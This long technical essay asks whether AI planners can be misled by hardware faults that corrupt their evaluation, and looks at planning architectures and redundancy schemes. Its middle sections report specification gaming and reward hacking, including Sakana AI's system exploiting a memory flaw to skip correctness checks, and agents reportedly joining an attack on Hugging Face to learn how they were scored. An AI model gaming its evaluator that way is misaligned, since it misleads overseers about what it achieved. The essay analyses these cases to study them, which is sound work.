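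*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the score itself was misleading. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally control the timing. Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation did not work. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

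Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They were picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The radio signal stayed steady for the two milliseconds each test took, so these circuits scored well. This was again a physical effect, and all the parts were working properly. A radio could satisfy the scoring rule as well as an oscillator could, so the error was in S.

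Another result from the same laboratory bears more directly on the commenter's argument about history. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again when reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits depended on some initial condition, such as an electrical charge, that only this order produced. So a search can favour circuits that rely on the hardware's history if that history (z in the notation above) is the same in every test.

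### Flaws in the evaluator's software

There are much clearer cases of searches exploiting software flaws. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who use artificial evolution for stories, and published 32 of the 90 they received. They chose the stories for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen.

One story closely resembles Chantiel's scenario. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on an aircraft carrier. A simulator gave high scores to solutions that put little stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search but got almost perfect solutions nearly at once. They applied an enormous force, which would have been disastrous in a real landing. The number was too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the simulator sometimes gave the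 landing a perfect score for using no force.

Other cases in the collection are similar:

- Simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which made rounding-type errors in the simulated physics add up and push them through the water at impossible speeds.
- A program playing the video game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost endlessly, raising the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million.
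- A program that was supposed to be repairing other programs produced one that deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and to its competitors.

The commenter could fairly answer that these were all software flaws, whereas the dispute was about hardware. But a search that receives only scores responds to both kinds of flaw in the same way. If a badly designed chip had turned Feldt's large forces into zeros, the scores would have been the same, and so would the winning solutions. The more important difference is that the overflow was far easier to hit than a 64-bit pattern, because any sufficiently large force could trigger it.

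In February 2025, the company Sakana AI published the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to propose candidates. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system for translating ordinary machine-learning code into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and making those kernels faster. The models tried included DeepSeek R1 and several from OpenAI, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not confirm them.

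By 24 February, the company had admitted that the system sometimes cheated. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the check that its kernels gave correct answers. The flaw was in the software, not the chips.

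Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of tests for AI-written kernels, lists a similar trick, in which some kernels that do nothing still pass because of the way the evaluation code reuses memory. Whether such a kernel passes depends on what the machine ran just before, so this is another case of a history that repeats from test to test. The problem isn't confined to one company's system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of runs with three leading models, treats raising a proxy score without achieving the real aim as a central failure of systems that improve code repeatedly.

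The CUDA Engineer's search was also less random than Thompson's because it used language models. These models learn from huge amounts of code, which probably include many test programs and descriptions of their bugs, so they may propose an exploit that a long series of random changes would be very unlikely to produce.

### Agents that investigate how they are scored

Some recent AI agents seem to take a direct interest in their evaluators. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counts as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counts as success, but considered neither figure robust. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood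 Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their scorer worked.

This is a problem for the commenter, who assumes that a planner has only the information its programmer passes to it. An agent that can look around may find a description of its evaluator that nobody meant to give it. R then grows while the agent is working. Descriptions of rowhammer and well-known chip defects are public, so an agent may know about some hardware faults before it starts. The commenter's reply still describes A* well, since A* can only request scores, but it gives much less reason for confidence in an agent that can read and run experiments. However, neither of these reports describes an agent exploiting a fault in its evaluator's hardware.

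### The missing hardware case

No optimiser in these cases selected a plan because a real hardware fault had corrupted its score. Such a case may be documented elsewhere, but it would be hard to recognise. A researcher would have to notice that the winning score was wrong, rule out errors in the code, and then trace the problem to the machine. Nicely needed months to do this for a fault that gave the same wrong answer every time. A transient fault would disappear when the researcher reran the evaluation, and many people would dismiss it as a glitch.

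Software flaws may also hide hardware faults. Feldt's search had perfect scores almost immediately because of the overflow. A later hardware fault could have changed the winner only by worsening the winning solution's score or by giving another solution a score better than perfect.

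## The view that some architectures take no utility function

A capable system that computes no scores when choosing what to do would be the simplest counterexample to Chantiel's claim. A thermostat heats a room without comparing plans, and a chatbot can answer a question without writing and grading several answers. But the chatbot's behaviour usually comes from training that did grade answers, and it still runs on hardware that can fail. Whether such a system is an exception depends on where its objective is and when a machine computes it.

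### Where practical systems keep their objective

| Method | Form of the objective | When the machine computes it | What a fault there could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining | For every partial route | Make a bad route look cheap |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Results of simulated games | After every simulated game | Raise the average for a bad move |
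| Sampling-based model-predictive control | Cost of a simulated movement | Many times a second | Cause a bad movement until the next calculation |
| Evolutionary search | A program that tests candidates | Once per candidate | Make a bad candidate the parent of many others |
| Best-of-n sampling | A reward model | Once per draft answer | Deliver a bad answer |
| Gradient-based planning | A cost with a slope | At every adjustment to the plan | Push the plan in a wrong direction |
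| Linear programming | A list of coefficients | Throughout the solving | Solve the wrong problem |
| SAT solving and classical planning | A condition to meet | When the search checks the condition | Accept a plan that fails |
| Reinforcement learning of a policy | A reward | In training | Strengthen a bad habit |
| Imitation | Difference from recorded examples | In training | Distort the policy |
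| Decision Transformer | A target entered as an input | At the start, with updates as rewards arrive | Request the wrong level of performance |

A* is the planner in Chantiel's one-line program. When planning a route, it always extends the partial route with the lowest total of travel time so far and estimated time remaining. Each longer route's total includes the time for the partial route it extends, so one error can affect many routes. If the stored time for a street flips from 40 minutes to −40, every route through that street looks 80 minutes quicker.

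Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, simulates many continuations of each move and averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of small errors. If a move's average covers 1,000 simulated games with results between −1 and 1, an error that turns one loss into a win raises the average by only 0.002. But a single result of 10³⁸ would outweigh the other 999, so averaging protects the program only if something also limits the size of each result.

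Robots often use sampling-based model-predictive control. The program simulates perhaps a thousand random movements, scores them, combines the best ones, carries out only the first moment of the result and then starts again. Some versions give nearly all the weight to a movement that scores far better than the rest, so a large enough scoring error affects them as it would a planner that picks the movement with the best score. A transient fault, however, lasts only until the next calculation, a fraction of a second later.

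Evolutionary search is more exposed because it usually stores scores. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the programs that do well in automatic tests as starting points for more changes. One false score could influence thousands of later candidates, although retesting the final program would probably reveal the error. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question and a reward model picks one. Often n is small. With 16 answers and the earlier illustrative fault rate of one in a trillion per evaluation, the chance of a corrupted winner is 16 in a trillion.

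All five of these methods score candidates while deciding, so none is the exception Chantiel asked for. But they show that the same wrong number can last for milliseconds or weeks, depending on what the program does with it.

### Following the slope of a score

Some planners adjust one plan repeatedly instead of comparing many. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early example from 1990, in which Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a network that chooses actions with a network that predicts their results. Before taking any real actions, the system runs both networks for a fixed number of imagined steps, works out how changes in its behaviour would affect a predicted "pain" or cost, and adjusts its behaviour to reduce it.

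A planner of this kind needs the slope of the cost and may never calculate the cost itself. Suppose a program has to find the x that minimises (x − 3)². The slope is 2(x − 3), and the program can use it to move x downhill without calculating (x − 3)². A fault that corrupted only the calculated cost would not affect the program's choice of x.

The program might recover from a fault in the slope. If each step removes 20 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, and a fault sets x to a million, the program needs 83 correct steps to get back to within 0.01 of the answer. Most real cost functions have many local minima, so the program might settle in a worse one after a fault. A fault on the last step would also leave no time for recovery.

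This is at least a partial exception. The objective still goes into the planner, and an error in calculating the score can still mislead it. But the planner does not keep the highest score it has seen, which is what let one false score decide the outcome in Chantiel's loop.

### Objectives written as symbols

Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities when the objective and the limits are all simple sums. Suppose the depot earns £3 for each express parcel and £2 for each ordinary one. The van holds ten parcels, only six express parcels are waiting, and there are plenty of ordinary ones. If x is the number of express parcels and y the number of ordinary ones, the problem is:

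maximise 3x + 2y, where x ≤ 6, x + y ≤ 10, and neither is negative

The best load is six express parcels and four ordinary ones, which earns £26. The standard method, the simplex method, starts at one corner of the region that the limits allow and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. It reads the coefficients 3 and 2 to find which moves will help. The passed representation (R) is the formula itself, so this is the closest match in ordinary software to the commenter's idea of handing the planner S instead of H.

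The coefficients are still stored in memory, where a bit can flip. But if exactly one bit flips in either coefficient before the solver starts, and the solver then works correctly, the depot never earns less than £18. The worst case is when the 2 becomes −2 or 0 and the solver leaves the ordinary parcels behind. Even a coefficient of 10³⁸ could not make the van carry 11 parcels, because the limits are separate from the objective. However, a fault in the limits or in the solver's arithmetic could still produce an impossible load.

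SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false, and they have no score to maximise. Similarly, a classical planner takes a description of the situation, a list of actions with their requirements and effects, and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Many classical planners guide the search with an estimate of how far away the goal is. A wrong estimate can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but the plan must still reach the goal to be accepted.

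A fault in that check can make the planner accept a plan that fails. But the check only accepts or rejects plans, so a fault cannot give one plan a vastly higher score than another, and the program can stop once it finds a plan that works. Some solvers also produce a certificate, so a separate checker can confirm the answer.

These methods meet Chantiel's request only for problems that people can write down as yes-or-no conditions, which include "all 20 parcels arrive by noon" but not "make the customers as happy as possible".

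### Objectives used only in training

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that a machine can run without scoring alternative plans. In a common family of methods called policy gradients, the program tries an action, receives a reward R, and changes the policy's weights θ according to:

θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that choice more likely. The number α scales the step in that direction, and a larger reward makes the step larger. Suppose the depot trains a policy this way, and the policy sends the van on Route C. If a fault turns the reward from 0.1 into 7, the step towards Route C is 70 times too large. Later trips with correct rewards can reduce the policy's preference for Route C.

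After training, the depot can delete the reward program and keep the policy. Companies train language models in much the same way. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the model's answers during training, and the finished model can run without either.

But a policy can also pick something because a number is too big. A trained language model still computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and favours those with high scores. If it chooses from 100,000 fragments and writes an answer 1,000 fragments long, it computes 100 million scores. If faults made one score in a trillion spuriously huge, about one answer in 10,000 would contain a fragment chosen because of a fault.

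But these scores don't measure how good an outcome would be, and the error picks out one fragment instead of a whole plan. In an essay, the result would probably be a strange word, like the odd dot in Chantiel's picture, and the model might correct itself in the next sentence. A model that controls a computer could do more damage if the stray fragment fell in the middle of a command to delete files.

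Imitation learning uses no reward, even in training. The training program adjusts the policy until it predicts what people did in recorded examples. The program still has a number to reduce, called the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the examples. No part of the system represents which outcomes people want, except indirectly, in that the people in the recordings presumably wanted something.

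The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is trained on recorded behaviour labelled with the total reward that followed. The user enters a desired total reward, and the network predicts an action consistent with it. As rewards arrive, the program subtracts them from the target. A flipped bit could change a target of 0.9 into an enormous number, but the network would not search for a plan to achieve it. Its behaviour would probably be erratic, because the input would be unlike anything in its training data.

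### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction that helps explain why some of these systems have an evaluator to corrupt and others don't. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that keeps changing a candidate solution and becomes less likely to accept worse ones as it runs.

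A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensors as it flies, and every decision affects the options that remain. A selection process can try several options and keep the best, and both its options and its utility function are explicit. Demski points out that a controller need not represent its utility explicitly, so an observer may have to infer one from what the controller does.

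A real thermostat stores its target temperature, but Demski imagines a more complicated version, with many sensors and many ways of correcting the temperature, in which no one place represents the target. Plants similarly achieve complicated things without any apparent target written down inside them.

Controllers also respond to hardware faults differently. If a thermostat misreads one temperature, the heating may come on when it shouldn't, but the next correct reading switches it off. The thermostat doesn't compare options, so it can't choose a bad one because a fault raised its score. A fault in a stored target is worse. In the 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a target of 20 degrees into 320, and the heating would then never switch off. Feedback cannot correct this error, because the controller uses the stored target to judge whether the temperature is right.

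The examples of thermostats and plants are of little help to Chantiel, because the original worry was about powerful planners. According to Demski, the best way we know to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A chess program is a controller in the game because it can't take back its moves. But before each move it considers and evaluates many possibilities, so it is also a selection process with an evaluator that can go wrong. It is also common for a search to produce a controller. A neural network that controls a robot may contain no search, but a training program searched for its weights.

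Demski presents selection and control as loose clusters and admits to still being somewhat confused about them. One borderline case is a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. The machines stay the same however often the gambler plays, as in selection, but every choice costs real money, as in control. For hardware faults, it is probably more useful to know whether the program compares numbers and keeps the largest.

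### A cost module that training cannot change

Some proposals for more general AI systems put the objective in a fixed component. One of the best-known is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI published a shorter account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022).

The system would decide what to do as follows:

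1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module turns those states into a single number for "discomfort".
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to make the predicted discomfort as low as possible, carries out the first action or the first few, and the process starts again.

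The actor normally adjusts its actions by following the slope of the cost. If the actions are discrete, it can use dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining the solutions to shorter ones. LeCun and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) both compare the whole process to model-predictive control.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures the agent's current discomfort, and designers fix it in advance. It might be high when the machine is near a fire and low when a legged robot is standing up. Meta AI also mentions damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules as sources of cost. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs.

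LeCun calls the intrinsic cost hard-wired and immutable, meaning that training cannot change it. This does not solve Chantiel's problem, because the intrinsic cost is still calculated on a chip. Designers could store its numbers in read-only memory, where they would be harder to corrupt, but a fault could still affect the arithmetic or the calculation of the predicted state that the cost takes as input. The intrinsic cost is also not completely fixed, because LeCun allows the configurator, a module that sets up the others for each task, to modulate it.

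A brief fault could also have lasting effects in this design. The critic learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. If a fault causes a fire to be recorded as comfortable, the critic could learn from that record long after the hardware has returned to normal. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes training a policy on the actions found by this planning process, so that the policy can then act without planning. A policy trained on a corrupted plan might copy the mistake. But once the policy is good enough, the machine would compute its cost much less often, so faults would have fewer opportunities to corrupt it.

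Critics of the design have focused on whether people could write the right cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to the controllable and kind AI that LeCun hopes for, but only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost. In the comments, a reader suggested that the intrinsic cost takes its input from the world model's internal representations, not from raw sensor data. The critique's author asked in reply how a fixed module could keep reading those representations as the world model learns. If the numbers that once meant "fire" come to mean something else, the module will give wrong scores even if the hardware has no faults.

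### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does not use the word "utility" for its objective. An active inference agent has a probability distribution over what it will observe, and it treats the observations it prefers as more likely. On this account, an animal that needs to stay warm expects to be warm and acts to make that expectation come true. Some supporters have argued that this removes the need for rewards.

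The agent compares possible courses of action by a quantity called expected free energy, and favours those with less of it. One common way of writing it is:

expected free energy = −(expected value of ln P(o)) − (expected information gain)

P(o) is the preferred probability of an observation o, and ln is the natural logarithm. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn. If it expects to learn the same amount from two courses of action, the agent favours the one with the higher expected ln P(o), just as an ordinary planner favours higher expected utility.

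The depot's utility function is easy to convert into preferred probabilities. Each outcome's probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its utility, divided by the sum of these values for all three outcomes so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Outcome | Utility | Preferred probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 parcels on time | 0.9 | 0.472 | −0.75 |
| 10 parcels on time | 0.5 | 0.316 | −1.15 |
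| 2 parcels on time | 0.1 | 0.212 | −1.55 |

The logarithms are 0.4 apart, the same as the utilities. The conversion subtracted about 1.65 from every score, which cannot change the ranking.

An active inference machine has to compute the expected free energy of each option while deciding, so it is not an exception. The probabilities do make some errors easier to spot. A probability can't be more than 1, so its logarithm can't be more than 0, and a program could reject any higher value.

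The logarithm also shrinks huge errors, but not enough to make them harmless. If the top exponent bit of the 0.212 flips, the stored probability becomes about 7 × 10³⁷. Its logarithm is only 87, but that is still far above −0.75, so the depot chooses the route on which two parcels arrive on time. A fault can also turn the probability of some outcome into 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. If every route has even a tiny chance of that outcome, every route scores minus infinity and the planner can't rank them.

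### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

An alternative comes from one of the researchers who objected to designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans to get a high grade from another part. In the researcher's main example, a mother can choose between two ways of changing the motives of her child, who has been misbehaving at school.

She could create "evaluation-child", who cares above all about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. This child has a reason to look for anything that would raise her evaluation, including ways of fooling her. Or she could create "value-child", who cares about working hard. This child might predict that talking to friends about a video game will be distracting in the next maths class, and so ask someone about the homework instead. Value-child plans, and judges some plans better than others, but does not search for the plan with the highest possible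 rating.

The researcher thinks of values as a large number of learned influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets may have thousands of these influences, such as a tendency to favour a plan that leads to sweets when hungry. If we removed some of them or changed their strength, the person would still like sweets. This could help protect an AI against hardware faults. If a utility function passes every score through one stored weight, a single sign flip can reverse the whole function, whereas the same fault in one of several thousand influences reverses only that influence. The protection fails if the fault makes one influence so strong that it outweighs all the others.

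An agent of this kind could also avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it. The researcher imagines an agent that values diamonds and could consider a plan that would trick it into giving the highest score its computer can store. The agent first decides whether thinking about that plan is worthwhile. It predicts that being tricked would not produce diamonds, so it scores thinking about the plan at −1 and thinks about something else.

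This resembles the argument that Chantiel's agent would repair its own evaluator. The agent may avoid a misleading plan by reflecting, but it will not predict which calculation a stray particle will corrupt.

The researcher also rejects approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they predict an overseer would rate most highly. These agents choose one action at a time, so they have far fewer options than an agent choosing between long plans. The researcher thinks the problem would be fairly mild if there were only a few possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, the agent is likely to find text that misleads the overseer. There are 10⁸⁰⁰ ways to string together 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Nearly all are gibberish, but an overseer would have to respond sensibly to any the agent might find.

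The researcher did not think a cleverer grader would be enough, and was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 per cent confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

### Do these agents still contain graders?

The researcher sketched the alternative as a short program. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, predicts their results and adopts the first change that leads to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. One critic said that this looked like a completely standard planner, because it has a function that scores outcomes and a loop that raises the score.

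The researcher answered that the objection was to systems devoted to maximising a grader's output, not to every system containing a grader. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun uses a grader without being devoted to maximising its output. According to the researcher, it also matters where the plans come from. An agent trained to make diamonds will tend to think of plans about diamonds, while one trained to get high grades will tend to think of plans about the grader. But the researcher admitted that they had not found a precise definition that separates the two kinds of system.

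For Chantiel's purposes, the critic doesn't need a utility function. The program sends each predicted outcome to a scoring function and keeps a plan that scores higher, so it would keep a plan with a false score of 999,999,999, just as Chantiel's loop does.

Such an architecture does change how often the agent computes a score. The researcher reports usually considering at most three plans. If one evaluation in a trillion is faulty, the chance of a fault among three is about three in a trillion. Critics were not reassured, because good plans do not appear at random, so some process must have selected the three. If that process is a trained network, the important errors may be in its training.

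Another commenter questioned whether value-child's resilience has anything to do with not having a grader. A grader that compared each plan with a billion patterns and averaged the results would also survive the loss of a few. This seems right, at least for hardware faults. The protection comes from spreading the objective over many small parts, and an engineer could do that in an ordinary evaluator.

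A third objection is that an agent might not stay like value-child. Thoughtful people sometimes study their own habits, decide what those habits are for, and then pursue that aim deliberately. A sufficiently reflective AI might do the same and write itself the explicit utility function that its designers left out, though this is speculative. Critics also warned that if searching harder achieves more, companies may prefer a system that does so to a safer one that considers only three plans.

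### Weights, training and fallible memory

Hardware faults can still corrupt a policy that has no evaluator. A large policy has billions of weights, and if a bit flips in one of them, every decision that uses that weight uses the wrong value until somebody reloads the original. In experiments on trained networks, the effects of such errors have ranged from none to complete failure.

However, the machine does not search through many possible actions for the one that an error makes look best. A fault in its policy can still cause a wrong action, just as a misprint on the depot's instruction card might send the van the wrong way. Running the policy more often gives faults more opportunities to occur, as with any program, but a fault in one decision does not automatically take precedence over the results of all the others.

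The training program also runs on hardware, and it usually performs far more calculations than a single decision requires. Suppose it averages 1,000 rewards between 0 and 1 before each change to the weights. A fault that turns one 0 into a 1 raises the average by 0.001, while a fault that turns one 0 into 999,999,999 raises it by about a million. Engineers commonly limit the size of each change to the weights, so even the larger fault might cause only one bad step among perhaps 100,000.

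Errors cancel out like this only if they are random. A persistent defect could push the weights in the same direction every time the faulty chip handles a particular calculation. A fault triggered by a particular input could do so on every machine at once. Reinforcement learning would make this worse if the policy could learn to produce that input, because training would then reinforce a way of getting false reward, much as happened with the memory exploit in Sakana AI's system.

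People also choose between finished policies. A company that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best test score is running Chantiel's loop with 20 options. The risk from random faults is tiny with so few evaluations, and the company can repeat the tests before the release. Having time to check is an advantage of putting the objective in training, because a planner that computes a false score while controlling a vehicle may act on it within milliseconds.

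### A component or a description

Some people would deny that any capable agent can do without a utility function. They usually have in mind a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of Route A and a 50 per cent chance of Route C. If the preferences satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions are:

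- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which one the agent prefers.

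The theorem proves only that a function with this property exists. The agent need not store the function or calculate anything with it. A driver who follows a card may have coherent preferences, though nothing in the card computes expected utility. The function is also not unique, because doubling every utility and adding three changes no preference.

Without conditions like these, we can describe any behaviour as maximising utility by assigning a value of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A function built this way would fit a thermostat, a chess program or a falling stone, but it would not explain how any of them works.

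Behaviour alone also leaves open which function the agent is supposed to be maximising. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered attempts to work out what people want from what they do. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns it into actions, and showed that the same behaviour is compatible with very different pairs. If the depot always chooses Route A, it may be maximising scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It may equally be minimising scores of −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. In symbols, if planner p maximises and planner q minimises:

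p(U) = q(−U)

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's reward function, because some plainly wrong pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any pair could be. We would need to make other assumptions about the agent or look inside it.

The effect of a hardware fault depends heavily on how the depot works internally. A sign flip in the stored scores makes the maximising depot choose Route C. In the minimising depot, the same fault turns the negative scores positive, so the depot also chooses Route C, whose score of 0.1 is now the lowest. But if a single fault reverses both the scores and the direction of the comparison, the depot still chooses Route A. An observer who knows only that the van used to take Route A can't tell which of these faults is possible, or whether the depot stores any scores at all.

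Chantiel's question was about a utility function that is a component of the system, because only a component has bits that can flip. The driver's card has no such component. If rain smudges the card so that it reads "Route C", we could accurately describe the driver as maximising a function that ranks Route C first, even though nothing in the van computes that function.

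## Repeating the evaluation and voting

A planner can keep its utility function and still avoid most false scores if the machine computes the important scores more than once. If a particle flips a bit during one calculation, another particle is very unlikely to flip the same bit during the repeat. Engineers have used this kind of redundancy for decades in computer memory, aircraft and railway signals. The commenter who argued that an AI would repair its own evaluator also expected redundancy to handle random hardware failures.

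### Three uses of spare hardware

Error-correcting memory protects a number between the moment the computer stores it and the moment it reads it back. The memory keeps extra check bits, each of which records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A small version has four data bits (a, b, c and d) and three check bits:

| Check bit | Data bits it covers |
|---|---|
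| 1 | a, b, d |
| 2 | a, c, d |
| 3 | b, c, d |

If c flips, checks 2 and 3 fail and check 1 passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the memory can identify c and flip it back. Server memory typically has eight check bits for every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct any one flip and detect any two. The computer also has to read and repair the memory regularly, before a second flip occurs among the same bits. Gács (1986) makes the same point about unreliable machines in general, whose stored information decays unless they actively maintain it.

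This would undo a flipped exponent bit in Route B's stored score, but it would not help if the processor got the division wrong, because the memory would then preserve the wrong score.

Paired processors can catch errors in the calculation itself by doing the same work and comparing their outputs. A mismatch shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough if the system has a safe way to respond. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples. On the Airbus A310, two microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a set delay and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A planner can usually repeat the calculation, which is even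 easier.

With three processors, a majority vote can also supply the right answer. Suppose each gives a wrong score with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if exactly two fail, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has a probability of p³. The total is:

3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 per cent, the vote fails at most 0.03 per cent of the time. The true figure is usually lower, because two wrong processors can outvote the third only if they give the same wrong score. Voting makes things worse if p is above one half. Knight and Leveson also warn that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because it adds parts that can break.

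### Checking every plan or only the leader

In the earlier example, a planner scored a trillion plans (N = 10¹²), each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a spuriously huge score (p = 10⁻¹²), and had a 63 per cent chance of choosing a corrupted plan. If three processors vote on every plan's score, that chance falls to about 3Np², or three in a trillion, but the search needs three trillion evaluations.

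Another method takes much less computation. Whenever a plan beats the best one so far, the machine scores it a second time and discards it if the two scores differ. A fault can now cause the wrong plan to be chosen only if that plan gets a false score twice, so the risk is about Np², or one in a trillion. If the plans come in random order, a search of a trillion plans needs only about 29 second scorings on average, about 28 for correctly scored plans and one for a plan with a false score.

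| Method | Evaluations | Chance that a corrupted plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10¹² | 63% |
| Vote on every plan | 3 × 10¹² | About 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Score each new leader twice | 10¹² + about 29 | About 10⁻¹² |

Unlike the method that uses less computation, voting also recovers good plans whose scores are too low, but losing one good plan out of many rarely matters.

Both figures are based on the assumptions that all faults are transient and independent and that the voting and comparing never go wrong. Suppose a voter turns three correct scores into a false one once in 10¹⁵ votes. Over a trillion votes, the chance of this is 0.1 per cent, about 300 million times the risk in the table. The method that needs less computation is much less sensitive to such errors. A faulty comparison matters only when a false score has taken the lead, which happens about once in the whole search. If comparisons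 also fail once in 10¹⁵ times, they add only about 10⁻¹⁵ to the risk.

### Von Neumann's limits

John von Neumann worked out how reliable a machine can be if every part of it can fail, including the voters. He presented the results in lectures in 1952, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, and published them in 1956. In his model, each part fails with the same probability ε, whatever its inputs and whatever the other parts are doing. One of the parts is a voter with three inputs. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the voter's output is wrong with probability:

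ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the voter is perfect, ε is zero and this becomes the formula for a simple majority vote. Von Neumann considered what happens when the outputs go through repeated rounds of such votes. If ε is less than 1/6, the error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, voters that fail 8 per cent of the time can hold the error rate at roughly 10 per cent. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

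Keeping a whole calculation reliable is harder than preserving one bit. Von Neumann's first design works only if ε is below 0.73 per cent, and each step in the calculation roughly triples the number of parts needed. A calculation with 160 steps in a row would need more parts than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

His second design replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands. If at least 93 per cent of the wires in a bundle carry a pulse, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 per cent do, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each step, extra parts push the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a pulse. This design tolerates any ε below 1.07 per cent, and a little more redundancy makes it far more reliable. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds and failing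 once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need 14,000 copies of everything. With 17,500 copies, it would be 1,600 times more reliable.

Later work found how much noise such machines can tolerate in principle. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists the limits for circuits where each part sends its output to only one other part: about 8.9 per cent for parts with two inputs, 16.7 per cent for three and 23.3 per cent for five. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the two-input figure is exact for these circuits, but whether it also holds for circuits in general was still a conjecture. Tan and colleagues show that parts with two inputs can tolerate up to 16.7 per cent if their wires can carry a third signal, which can mean "error". This signal is similar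 to a disagreement between the paired processors, which also indicates an error.

A chip that gets one evaluation in a trillion wrong is far from these limits. Von Neumann also noted that a machine with a single output wire cannot be more reliable than the last part that feeds it, whatever the error rate. Bundles avoid this limit only as long as the answer can remain a bundle. The depot has to send its van on one route, so some part has to turn the bundle into a single instruction. That part can fail, but it has to work only once per decision rather than once for every plan.

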